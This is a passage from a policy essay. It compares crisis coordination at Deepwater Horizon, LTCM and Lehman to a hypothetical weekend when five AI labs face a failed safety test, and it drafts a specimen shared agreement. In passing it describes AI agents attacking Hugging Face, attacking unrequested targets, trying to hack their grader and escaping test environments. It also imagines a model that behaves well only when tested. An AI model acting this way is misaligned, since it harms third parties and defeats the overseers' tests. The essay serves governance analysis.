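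BP wanted the leak stopped as much as anyone, since it faced federal penalties of up to $1,000 for each barrel spilled, or $3,000 if it had been grossly negligent. The same penalties gave it a reason to prefer a low estimate of the flow. BP's early figure was 1,000 barrels a day. Government scientists raised that to 5,000 on 28 April, and the true rate was many times higher still. In late May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the well to push the oil back down. One of its senior engineers thought the method unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. On the day it began, another BP engineer gave a senior official a limit of 13,000, and the official replied that a government team was about to publish a minimum estimate of between 12,000 and 25,000. They went ahead, but gave up after three days of pumping. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to obstructing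 Congress by misleading it about the flow rate.

BP's teams met through the night of 28 May to work out why the top kill had failed, at times behind closed doors. Lars Herbst of MMS and Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, walked into one of these meetings and said they had a right to be there. The BP staff were surprised, because officials had apparently never insisted before. After that night the government supervised far more closely, and scientists working under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, approved BP's plans before they went to the admiral in charge. The government had the authority to direct BP from the beginning but took more than five weeks to be able to use it. Chu's team had no role in the unified command and worked 15 floors away from the other officials in BP's building, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil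 spill*.

The president and the governors, who outranked the people in the command, caused some of the confusion. A regional team of agencies was supposed to decide on the use of chemical dispersants, and had approved some uses before the spill. Once dispersants were in the news, the head of the EPA made those decisions herself. In May President Obama promised to triple the federal effort. Coast Guard officers who believed they already had enough equipment added more, and regularly reported their progress toward tripling the effort.

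All five Gulf governors made themselves their state's representative at some point. In Louisiana, Governor Bobby Jindal removed the official the state had named before the spill, and every decision then had to go through Jindal's office. The Gulf states were used to hurricanes, where the state runs the response and Washington supplies money and help. Jindal's advisers reportedly spent days working out whether hurricane law or spill law applied. BP gave four states $25 million each outside the command. Some of the money bought floating barriers, which the command could not send where they would have done the most good.

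BP stopped the flow on 15 July, 87 days after the blowout. The inquiry's staff did not settle whether BP's leading role had made the response less effective, and their drafts rely partly on confidential interviews with officials who had reputations to protect. The staff were clearer that the public never accepted the arrangement. When a Coast Guard admiral called BP "our partner" at a press conference, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano immediately corrected her.

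### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

The hedge fund LTCM held more than $125 billion in assets in August 1998 on a few billion dollars of its own capital. After Russia stopped paying its debts that month, investors everywhere rushed to safety, and the fund lost over half its capital for the year. If it defaulted, more than 75 firms that traded with it would have tried to sell at the same time. William McDonough, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress in *Statement by William J. McDonough* (1998) that those firms' losses alone would not have justified stepping in. He feared that the selling would shut down credit markets and hurt people who had never dealt with the fund.

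He had no regulatory authority over LTCM and offered no public money, but he could telephone people and lend them a room. The fund's partners had called him early in September, and on Sunday 20 September they showed their books to a team from the New York Fed and the Treasury. Early on Tuesday the Fed brought in Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, which it thought knew most about the fund and had a strong interest in a solution. The Swiss bank UBS joined them. The four split into three working groups, two to see whether anyone could take over parts of the portfolio and one to design a joint rescue. By that afternoon only the joint rescue still looked possible.

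That evening the four argued over a draft of the terms, and at 8:30 the Fed opened the meeting to thirteen firms. On Wednesday morning McDonough halted the talks for about two hours because another group of investors had offered to buy the portfolio. That offer lapsed, and after five more hours of bargaining fourteen firms reached an agreement. They put in about $3.6 billion for 90 percent of the fund and control of it, according to the official study, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). Eleven firms paid $300 million each, and three, including Lehman Brothers, paid less. McDonough did not name the two firms that declined, but they are usually identified as Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole. Bear Stearns handled the fund's trades and had already demanded extra collateral, so it may have had less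 to fear from the fund's collapse.

The other firms paid because a collapse would have cost them a similar amount. LTCM told them that its 17 largest trading partners could together lose $3 billion to $5 billion, and some firms in the group expected to lose $300 million to $500 million each. Even so, the decision was close. If a firm expected to lose $500 million in a collapse and thought its refusal would make one 40 percentage points more likely, refusing would cost it $200 million on average. Paying $300 million therefore made sense only if its share of the fund was worth at least $100 million. The portfolio recovered and the firms got their money back, but that was not certain in September.

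Officials and traders disagreed about how hard the Fed had pushed. In *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* (1998), Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, testified that the New York Fed had only meant to make an orderly private solution more likely. McDonough insisted that no Fed official had pressured anyone. CNNMoney's *LTCM bailout was Plan B* (1998) reported that the plan seemed to be the Fed's work. It quoted the fund manager Stanley Druckenmiller, who said that Greenspan had objected to another plan for the fund and pressed for a slower sale of its assets. Greenspan and McDonough were defending themselves against the charge of a bailout. The Fed also supervised several of the banks at the talks, and their chief executives would have had that in mind.

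### The Lehman weekend, 2008

Ten years later, with Lehman Brothers close to failure, the New York Fed tried again. On the evening of Friday 12 September 2008, the heads of the big Wall Street firms gathered at its offices. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, told them that the government would not bail Lehman out and that only a private solution was left, according to CNNMoney's *Three days that shook the world* (2008). The two possible buyers were Bank of America and the British bank Barclays. Barclays did not want Lehman's worst assets, so Lehman's rivals would have to finance them.

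The rival banks were in a worse state than in 1998. All of them were losing money, according to Taipei Times (2009), and they had little appetite for another collective rescue. Bank of America's chief executive, Ken Lewis, told the official inquiry into the crisis, the FCIC, that Lehman had overvalued its property and other assets, and the banks' experts could not agree whether the firm was solvent. The banks would also be paying to help one competitor buy another. Still, by Sunday morning they had financing terms that people were happy with, one participant told CNNMoney (2008).

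At about 9:45 that morning Paulson told Lehman's president that the deal was off because the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the British regulator, had turned it down. Under British rules, Barclays's shareholders had to vote on a purchase of that size, which would take weeks. Until then someone had to guarantee Lehman's trades, or its trading partners would stop dealing with it on Monday. Barclays could not give an unlimited guarantee before the vote, and Paulson had ruled out public money.

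British officials give the opposite account. They had said they would accept the purchase only with a large guarantee from Wall Street or the US Treasury. Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* reports that over the weekend the FSA's chief executive spoke to the head of Barclays every half hour, and the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, made the British condition clear to Timothy Geithner, who had succeeded McDonough at the New York Fed. Channel 4's *Did US authorities try to palm off Lehman’s to Britain?* summarises the FSA's account, in which Geithner and the chairman of the American securities regulator each phoned McCarthy on the Sunday to ask him to waive the vote, and he refused.

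He had good reasons. The Bank of England thought that British banks were short of capital and that Barclays was taking on too much, and its deputy governor, John Gieve, later called the purchase "crackers". McCarthy was responsible for the safety of British banks, and Lehman's shortfall may have been too large for Barclays to cover. The delay in confronting the question is harder to excuse. Lehman's bankruptcy examiner found that the New York Fed's plan of 10 September already listed shareholder approval and the consent of foreign regulators as open issues (Valukas 2010, *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*). Both were still unresolved four days later, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on 15 September.

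### The three responses compared

| | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | LTCM, 1998 | Lehman, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenor's power | The Coast Guard could direct BP by law but knew little about deep wells | The New York Fed had no authority over the fund, though it supervised some of the banks | The Treasury and the New York Fed offered no public money and could not command the British regulator |
| What each party stood to lose | BP paid for every barrel; the states feared for their coasts and tourism | Up to about $500 million for some of the banks, all from the same collapse | Rivals feared a panic but also needed to save their own capital; the FSA feared for Barclays |
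| Deadline | None, while the oil kept flowing | A default possible by Wednesday 23 September | The opening of markets after the weekend |
| Preparation | National and local spill plans and named officers, but no tested way to stop a deep blowout quickly | No plan for the fund, though the Fed already had the bankers' trust | A plan with the decisive approvals still missing |
| Effect of one refusal | The coordinator could overrule it, but governors worked around him | The other banks paid more | It ended the purchase |

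Legal authority mattered less in these cases than one might expect. McDonough had no authority over LTCM, yet he got an agreement in about a day and a half. The Coast Guard had the legal right to direct BP but mostly watched for weeks. Its authority became useful only once the government had its own scientists, who could tell a good plan from a bad one.

The banks came to terms both times, faster than many governments would have. The 2008 purchase failed because Britain's FSA, which was not in the room, refused an approval that nobody else could give. If Crédit Agricole won't pay, fourteen other banks can each pay a little more, but no amount of American money can replace the FSA's approval. Before a crisis meeting starts, a convenor needs to know which parties' refusals the others can make up for and which they cannot. The British condition was known early, as the best caveats in a coalition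 are. The planners of the 1991 attack had designed it around the Arab governments' refusals, but on the Lehman weekend the Americans kept hoping that the British would drop their condition.

Three cases prove little, and two of them involve the same industry and the same convenor. Inquiries also tend to follow disasters and narrow escapes, so they seldom examine how an official prevented a crisis with a few phone calls.

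### Five labs at one command post

Suppose the labs' host government plays the role of the New York Fed in the test-failure case. Lab A would need to know which official to call and trust that person not to leak its problem to its rivals. LTCM's partners called the Fed because it talked to the markets every day. If Lab A and the official first speak during the crisis, they will spend part of that conversation learning who the other is.

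The convenor could then invite the labs that know most about the test, rather than all five, and have them draft terms on Friday night for the others to see on Saturday morning. Two labs could try to reproduce the failure while a third works on a replacement test. The rescue of 1998 went from first meeting to agreement in about a day and a half, a pace that would leave time for setbacks within a 72-hour window.

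Their shared objectives could look like the list at the chlorine spill. By Saturday evening, each lab finds out whether the test misses the behaviour in its own models. Until then, nobody releases a model on the basis of that test. On Sunday morning they meet again and decide what to do about products already on sale. Each lab directs its own staff, and both governments keep every power they had on Friday, including the power to investigate Lab A. When a politician asks why the company with the dangerous model is in the room, the answer will be that nobody else understands the model, just as BP was in the room because nobody else understood the well.

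But Lab A should not be the only one to estimate how bad the problem is. If a high estimate would take its model off the market, it has a reason to prefer a low one, as BP did with the flow rate. An outside team could measure the rate, but it will need people who know what to look for and access to the models. The government took five weeks to reach that point at Macondo, and here there are only about two hours of the 72 to spare for it.

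The second government, whose country has most of the customers, is in the FSA's position. It can make a withdrawal much less useful by declining to act, or prevent it by ruling that the five companies have broken its competition law. Its officials should say in advance what they would need in order to agree, and the convenor should find out whether anyone can provide it, because a shared list of open issues will be of little use on Sunday.

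A lab may have less to lose by refusing to cooperate than a bank did in 1998. A bank that refused to pay kept its $300 million but put its own money at greater risk, because the same collapse would hit it too. Suppose that each of the five labs earns $100 million a week from the affected models, and that half of the business a lab gives up by withdrawing goes to the labs still selling. If four withdraw and Lab E does not, E earns $300 million that week, three times its normal income, while much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on people who own no shares in the lab. The other banks made up for Crédit Agricole's refusal by paying more, but the other four labs can't withdraw E's model.

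A lab might still stop if it expected an accident to ruin all five labs, through lawsuits, angry customers or a hastily written law. Its position would then be closer to the banks', and it would prefer to stop as long as the others did. It is hard to know how far the labs believe this before someone's model has done serious damage.

The 2010 BP oil spill may be a useful comparison. In early May, Exxon, Shell and ConocoPhillips sent people to a meeting where BP admitted that it needed all the help it could get, and according to BP, nearly everyone in the industry who was asked agreed to help. They had good reason to, since nightly television coverage of the spill was bad for every company that drilled in deep water. That July, Exxon, Shell, Chevron and ConocoPhillips announced a $1 billion joint system for capping deep wells. But lending engineers was a small sacrifice, and none of this required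 companies to give up drilling. When the government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling at the end of May, companies that served the rigs sued and persuaded a judge to block it. The government had to issue a second order in July to keep the rigs idle.

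## What rivals can write into a shared intent

The oil companies that lent BP engineers in 2010 needed no elaborate written agreement, because they could all see the leak and wanted it to stop. Rival AI labs can't see a failed safety test in the same way. When Lab A calls on Friday night, people at the other labs will reread whatever their companies have signed to try to work out what they have to do.

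### Purpose, end state, limits and rules

Rivals can agree on a purpose, an end state, limits on what they will do, and a rule for a particular event. Each serves a different function, and drafters can easily include one and forget the others.

A purpose, such as keeping the public safe from models that nobody has properly tested, lets people improvise when the plan fails. An end state describes the conditions under which everyone can go back to normal work, for instance that each affected model has passed a new test. If the labs leave out the end state, those that withdraw a model will not know when they may sell it again, and each will decide for itself, based partly on what its rivals do.

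Limits state what a party will not do, even to achieve the purpose. Lab B might refuse to hand over its training data, much as the Arab governments in 1991 refused to enter Iraq. A rule for an event states what the parties will do when they observe it. For example, if two labs find that a shared test has failed, all five stop releasing models that relied on it. Even a tired executive can carry out such a rule at night without calling a meeting, which isn't possible with a purpose alone.

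Purposes are also easy to sign, since no company opposes safety. A drafter can test whether a clause would change a company's behavior by considering what the lawyer for the party least willing to comply, say Lab E near the end of a bad quarter, would tell its chief executive. The clause has no effect if the lawyer can honestly say that the company need do nothing differently.

### Agreement without shared reasons

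Labs do not need to agree on why they are acting. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a 1995 article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes agreements on what to do among people who disagree about the reasons or have never settled them. He was thinking mainly of judges, who often agree on who should win a case while holding different theories of the law. He argued that leaving the deeper reasons unstated lets people with deep disagreements live together, and spares the losers from hearing that their basic beliefs are wrong. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described a UNESCO discussion of human rights in the 1940s in which champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

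Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in 2021. They argued that people worried about AI's current harms and people worried about distant catastrophes could back some of the same measures.

The labs' leaders also have different reasons. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave his in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, after signing the White House accord on 29 September, said it should give people more confidence that the labs' technology "will work as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Amodei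 signed the same accord. So did President Trump, who had rejected a slowdown after Amodei's essay, as the newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

On the Saturday of the test-failure case, it would hardly matter which of these men was right. People who fear a catastrophe, lawsuits or losing customers can all see that they should stop relying on a broken test.

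The labs' reasons would matter again when they had to decide whether to resume. A lab that withdrew its model for fear of lawsuits will want to sell it again once its lawyers are satisfied, but one that feared losing control of the model may want to wait months. Parties who disagree about the purpose therefore need an exact end state more than others do, because they don't share a reason that would let them work one out.

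Sunstein also wrote about the opposite case, which he called incompletely specified agreements, where people accept a broad principle but disagree about what it requires. A constitution may protect freedom of speech and leave open whether an advertisement counts as speech. A country with a supreme court can live with such agreements for a long time. Much of what labs have signed or endorsed is also incompletely specified, but they have no such court.

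### The same words read two ways

In 1889 Italy and the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II signed the Treaty of Wuchale in two languages. The Amharic text allowed Menelik to use Italy's help in dealing with other governments, but the Italian text required him to, and Italy used that version to claim Ethiopia as a protectorate. No judge had authority over both countries. Menelik renounced the treaty, Italy invaded, and the Ethiopian army ended Italy's claim by defeating its troops at Adwa in 1896.

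AI companies all write in English but have had the same trouble. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July 2026, and Amodei linked to it in September when he set out his own plan for "pacing the frontier". His central sentence was "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He explained that companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, but need not halt training or technical progress.

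Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the frontier needed pacing. His one definite commitment was to match Amodei's promise to give evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic. "We will do the same", he wrote, as quoted in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the labs to slow the improvement of their models. Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Under Musk's version, a lab could improve its models as fast as it liked if it did not release the best ones. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning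 About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. In the test-failure case, Lab E could keep training a larger version of the suspect model all weekend and cite Musk's reply to claim that it was pacing itself.

"Employee-like access" has proved just as open to interpretation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that the labs have let evaluators in without giving them all the access the phrase promised, in order to protect their intellectual property. He may be right about the labs, but the phrase never specified how much access evaluators would get. A summer intern and the head of research are both employees, but usually only the head of research can see how the company trains its models.

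Even the name of what they want to control has two meanings. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two months later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on "superintelligence", meaning systems so much smarter than people that people might lose control of them. Under the government's usage, those limits would apply to all AI, including spam filters. People are unlikely to confuse the two meanings in conversation, but anyone who uses the word in a statute will have to choose one.

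### The texts and the test-failure case

By December 2026, Lab E's lawyer would have several documents to consult. They would be useful over the weekend only if they showed who must stop what, by when, and what would allow everyone to start again.

The oldest are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese lab Zhipu. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to assess its models against them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. That is a firmer promise to stop than anything in the White House accord.

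However, each company sets its own thresholds and does its own measuring. In the test-failure case, the labs had relied partly on the broken test to know that their models were below those thresholds. Neither lab would clearly be breaking its word if Lab B withdrew its model because it no longer knew where the model stood, while Lab E carried on because nobody had shown its model to be over the threshold.

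The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the one-page accord of 29 September, which contains four "layers of controls and audits". Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, "during training and deployment". An internal team makes sure these controls work and the company fixes any issues. An outside auditor or evaluator also checks, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

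A safety test that misses dangerous behaviour is a control that does not work, so Lab A would have to do something about it. But Lab A could "remediate" by repairing the test while it goes on selling the model, or by withdrawing the model until the test is repaired. The accord requires even less of the other labs, because it makes each company responsible for "its own technology", and they may not yet have found anything wrong with theirs. The signatories agreed to meet regularly about standards, so Lab A could raise the failure there, but it might have to wait for the next meeting.

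The accord also does not establish a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard, so the auditors of Labs A and B could examine the same failure and disagree about whether it matters. It does not cover Microsoft, whose chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

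On 3 December the signatories and the government's AI task force added dates. According to a Reuters dispatch in The Standard, the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, when their minimum internal standards are also due, they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Outsiders can check on New Year's Day whether Google, for example, has hired an auditor, but a company could meet all these deadlines for setting up oversight while its test was failing.

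The companies have not settled what the controls must watch for. In September the list was open-ended, with "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". By December it had become "critical areas". 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American outlet Semafor, notes that these still lack a full definition. If Lab A's new model has learned to behave well only when it detects a test, a lawyer could argue either way about whether that falls in a critical area.

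The description of models getting into technical systems also changed, from "unintended" ways in the September text to "unexpected" ways in the December one. A lab whose agents have broken out of a test environment before could call the next escape unintended but hardly unexpected. The change is probably loose drafting, but nobody is responsible for deciding which word applies.

In October, the task force told the labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This is the closest thing to a rule for an event, but it is unclear whether a test that failed before anyone was harmed counts as an incident.

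The two statements of 30 November are proposals and do not bind rivals. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News summarises in Japanese in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. The government or testers it approves would test and audit the models. Evaluators would work inside the labs. A much more capable model could not help to improve its successor for about 60 to 90 days, and the authorities could extend the wait. Models would have to meet safety and security standards set for their level of capability, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

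If this were law, Lab E's lawyer would have an answer, or could at least call a regulator. The wait might also help before the weekend starts. If Lab A finished its model ten days ago and discovers the failure now, the wait will have kept the model from helping to build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day version, during which models it has found safe to use internally may still work on safety and security research. Two weeks is a short time to find out that a test is wrong, so the longer wait Amodei wants legislators to require would catch more failures.

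In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman based their limits on capability instead of time. They wanted the limits to evolve, and labs to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested measuring capability with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that has narrowed each next word down to the equivalent of four equally likely choices has a perplexity of four, and a better model scores lower on the same passages. The labs would have to agree on the passages before they could compare scores.

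Such thresholds would do little for Lab A, because its model has the same perplexity on Friday night as it had on Thursday. The statement covers moving past a threshold, but leaves open what a lab should do if its evidence collapses after it has passed one. The closest guidance is that the proof at the first threshold should concern "monitorability", or how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman himself called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

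| Text | Who would have to act | What would stop | When | What counts as done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each signatory, for its own models | Development or deployment of a model whose risks are above the company's own thresholds | When the company finds that it cannot reduce the risks enough | Risks below those thresholds, by the company's own measure |
| Amodei's three steps and his rivals' replies, 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by admitting evaluators | Nothing in particular; capabilities improve more slowly or, for Musk, reach the public later | No date | "Adequate time" for safety work, which evaluators confirm |
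| White House accord, 29 September, with the dates set on 3 December | Each of the six signatories, for its own technology | Nothing; companies remedy "issues" | "Promptly" for issues; 31 December and 31 January for teams, auditors and standards | Controls "operating as intended" |
| Amodei's five principles, 30 November | Companies and a regulator, if legislators adopt the principles | Release, training or internal use of a model that poses unacceptable risk or misses its standard | When the regulator has followed a clear procedure | The model meets the standard for its capability |
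| Altman and Brockman's statement, 30 November | Every frontier lab, once they share a standard | Progress past a capability threshold | On reaching the threshold; no figure yet | "Sufficient" safeguards, with monitorability first |

The two November proposals could lead to different decisions about the same model. Suppose Lab B finishes a much stronger model on 1 March and demonstrates excellent safeguards the next day. Altman and Brockman's principles would let it use the model to help develop its successor at once, while Amodei's would require it to wait until at least 30 April.

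Amodei, Altman and Brockman all accept that no lab should go beyond a given level of capability without the safeguards for that level. Amodei would have a regulator enforce this condition, while Altman and Brockman wrote of common standards and left the largest question, how far AI should surpass people, to society. Rivals can accept the condition even if they disagree about who should enforce it, and it implies a rule for when a test fails. If a lab proved its safeguards with a test that turns out to be broken, it has not proved them. It would be awkward for either company to deny that days after publishing those statements.

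### Whether vague wording helps

Serious people defend vague wording because nobody can list the emergencies of the next few years, and a precise rule may cover the wrong one. If the labs had promised in the spring not to release any model that failed the standard safety test, Lab A could still have released its model, because it passed. A general promise to keep dangerous models away from the public would still have made sense on Friday. Courts have applied the old duty of reasonable care to steam trains and then to airliners without asking legislators to rewrite it each time.

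Vague wording also brings in parties who would refuse precise terms. The members of NATO could promise to help each other partly because each kept the right to decide what help it deemed necessary. Altman and Brockman want standards that "accommodate different technical approaches" and accept that interpreting them will take some judgment. Readers who trust companies to work out the details have less reason to mind that they are missing. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path toward self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

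A phrase like "reasonable care" works because a judge or jury eventually decides what it meant, and in an army the general decides. Rival labs have no one in that role. Suppose the five labs have promised to "suspend affected models until they are safe". Lab A takes "affected" to cover every model that relied on the broken test. Lab E takes it to cover only models in which someone has seen the dangerous behaviour, and its own models have barely been checked for it. Both readings are defensible, and each lab will find the reading that disrupts it least more convincing than it would have before the test broke.

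By Sunday Lab A can see that Lab E is still selling, but it can't tell whether Lab E has broken the agreement or read it differently. In one way this is worse than open defiance. If Lab A knew that Lab E had cheated, it could protest or stop cooperating, but now it first has to clarify what the agreement means.

Still, rivals can work out what a phrase means without a judge, if they start early enough. At the accord's regular meetings, each company could independently write down what it would do about an invented failure, and then they could compare answers, much as a commander tries out a draft on a few readers. After a few rounds, the companies would have a shared meaning for "affected" and would have heard one another use it. A new kind of failure would still surprise them, but they would have fewer words to argue about.

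The labs can also keep the purpose broad, since vagueness does least harm there. The rule should be exact about actions and deadlines, but it can refer to "the test on which a model's release relied" without naming this year's test. They can agree beforehand that if they still dispute the rule's meaning, the stricter reading holds for a fixed period, so they don't need a judge.

That would let any lab impose a harsh reading on its rivals. If each lab earns $100 million a week from the affected models, as in the earlier example, three days off the market would cost it about $43 million. A company might accept that loss once as a precaution, but it would be furious to take it again over a competitor's quibble, so the period has to be short.

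### A specimen

The following text is the author's own, and no company or government has adopted it.

> We want to prevent harm from model behaviour that a failed safety test missed. Within twelve hours of a second lab confirming the failure, each of us will stop releasing models that relied on the test and tell the others. Within 48 hours, we will withdraw any such model already on sale, unless outside testers find it unaffected. A model may return once outside testers have cleared it with a replacement test. Nobody has to hand over model weights or training data. If we disagree about what a word means, the stricter reading applies for 72 hours.

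The shared intent is 95 words long and contains a purpose, a rule, an end state, a limit and a way to handle disputes. If Lab A finds the failure at noon on Friday and Lab B confirms it by noon on Saturday, all five labs stop releases by midnight and withdraw affected models by noon on Monday, when the 72 hours run out. A lab that already has outside testers on site may be able to show in time that its model is unaffected. A lab that has to find testers on Sunday will probably have to withdraw its product for a while, which gives every lab a commercial reason to let testers in early.

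Suppose Lab E sells no model that relied on the test, but its engineers use one every day to write code and train its successor. Read literally, the specimen lets them continue, because they are neither releasing nor selling the model. Lab A could invoke the stricter reading, but "releasing" can't honestly be read to cover software that never leaves the company. The specimen's purpose still supports stopping this use, since a model used only inside a lab can do damage outside it. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei's principles cover internal use. The labs could repair the specimen by promising to stop "releasing or using" such models, "except to study them", since people have to run a model to find out what is wrong with it. This change brings the text to 101 words, and a few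 more like it would turn a short intent into a contract.

The case is harder if Lab D has published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run it. By Friday, thousands of copies are on other people's computers, and Lab D cannot withdraw them. The rule is useless to Lab D, but the purpose still helps its staff decide what to do. They can ask the websites that host the model to take it down, write a filter that blocks the dangerous behaviour, and telephone the largest users. They will also have to decide whether to warn everyone else, because attackers could learn from a public warning what the model can do.

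Lab D could have a new version tested and cleared, but it would never quite reach the end state because the old copies would still be in use. The other four labs would lose money every day they stayed off the market, and somebody would ask why they should wait for a problem that Lab D cannot fix. The specimen has no provision for this. It would be better for Lab D to declare when it signs, as a government declares a caveat, that it cannot recall its models, and for the labs to agree then on what it will do instead, such as sending its filter to every known host within twelve hours.

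## Recognising the crisis together

The countdown in the specimen agreement starts when a second lab confirms that the safety test has failed. Lab D can obey that rule only if someone tells it about the confirmation, and it will be reluctant to stop selling unless it expects that Labs B, C and E have heard too. Each lab therefore needs to know what the others know, as well as having accurate information itself.

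Common knowledge is the strictest form of shared recognition. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis used the idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain customs such as driving on the right, which last because each driver expects the others to follow them. Announcing something to a full room usually creates common knowledge at once, because each listener can see the others listening. If a crisis began on a Friday night, the labs would communicate by private message, which hardly ever creates common knowledge.

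### Two generals and a messenger

Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a valley held by their enemy. They win if both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the valley, where the enemy may catch him. Computer scientists took up the puzzle in the 1970s to think about machines that exchange messages over unreliable lines. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, 1990) gives the standard analysis.

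Suppose the first general sends "attack at dawn" and the messenger gets through. The second general now knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that he knows, so the first won't attack. The second sends the messenger back to confirm. When the confirmation arrives, the first general is satisfied, but the second doesn't know it arrived, and he knows the first would stay in camp without it. The first could confirm the confirmation, but then he wouldn't know whether that message arrived. Each message that gets through adds a layer of knowledge, but the generals always need another.

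Sending more messengers never solves the problem. Suppose the generals had a procedure that sometimes led to an attack but never sent one of them into battle alone. One of those attacks must have followed the fewest deliveries. If the last of those messengers had been caught, the general who sent him would not have known and would have attacked anyway. The other general would then have attacked too, since the procedure never leaves anyone alone. They would therefore have attacked after one delivery fewer, which contradicts the assumption that this was the fewest. The fewest must then be zero, which means they would attack even if no message got through, so generals who wait for a message before attacking will never attack.

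Halpern and Moses showed that if nobody can be sure exactly when messages will arrive, a group can't gain common knowledge by sending them, even if none are lost. This is because its members have to gain common knowledge at the same moment. But if their clocks agree and everyone knows that a notice will reach all of them by six o'clock, the notice becomes common knowledge at six.

### The electronic mail game

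The generals will act only if they are certain, and no company gets certainty. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein asked what happens when the players are willing to act without it, as long as the odds are good.

His game can be applied to two labs. On most weekends nothing is wrong, and each lab does best to keep selling. On a few weekends there is a crisis, which only Lab A can see. If both labs withdraw their models in a crisis, each gains $50 million, say by avoiding a lawsuit. A lab that withdraws alone loses $60 million, and a lab that keeps selling gains and loses nothing. In a crisis, Lab A's computer automatically emails Lab B's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is lost, which happens to one message in a hundred. Each lab then sees how many messages its own computer has sent and decides whether to withdraw.

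An average exchange lasts 100 messages, so each lab typically receives dozens of confirmations. Even then, Rubinstein proved, fully rational players never withdraw.

1. Suppose Lab B has received nothing. It is almost certainly an ordinary weekend, so B keeps selling.
2. Suppose Lab A has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either its message was lost, which has a probability of 1%, or the message arrived and B's reply was lost, which has a probability of 99% of 1%, or 0.99%. The chance that A's own message was lost is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.99), or about 50.25%. If it was lost, B has heard nothing and is selling. So A can put at most 49.75% on B withdrawing. Withdrawing would cost A about $5 million on average, and A keeps selling.
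3. Suppose Lab B has received one message, replied, and heard nothing more. By the same sum, the chance that its reply was lost is 50.25%, in which case A has heard nothing back and is selling. So B keeps selling.
4. The same reasoning applies to the lab with two messages on its screen, and to the lab with fifty.

Whoever sent the last message always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other lab is one message behind. A more reliable line does not solve this, because even if only one message in a thousand went missing, the probability would be 50.025%, still more than half.

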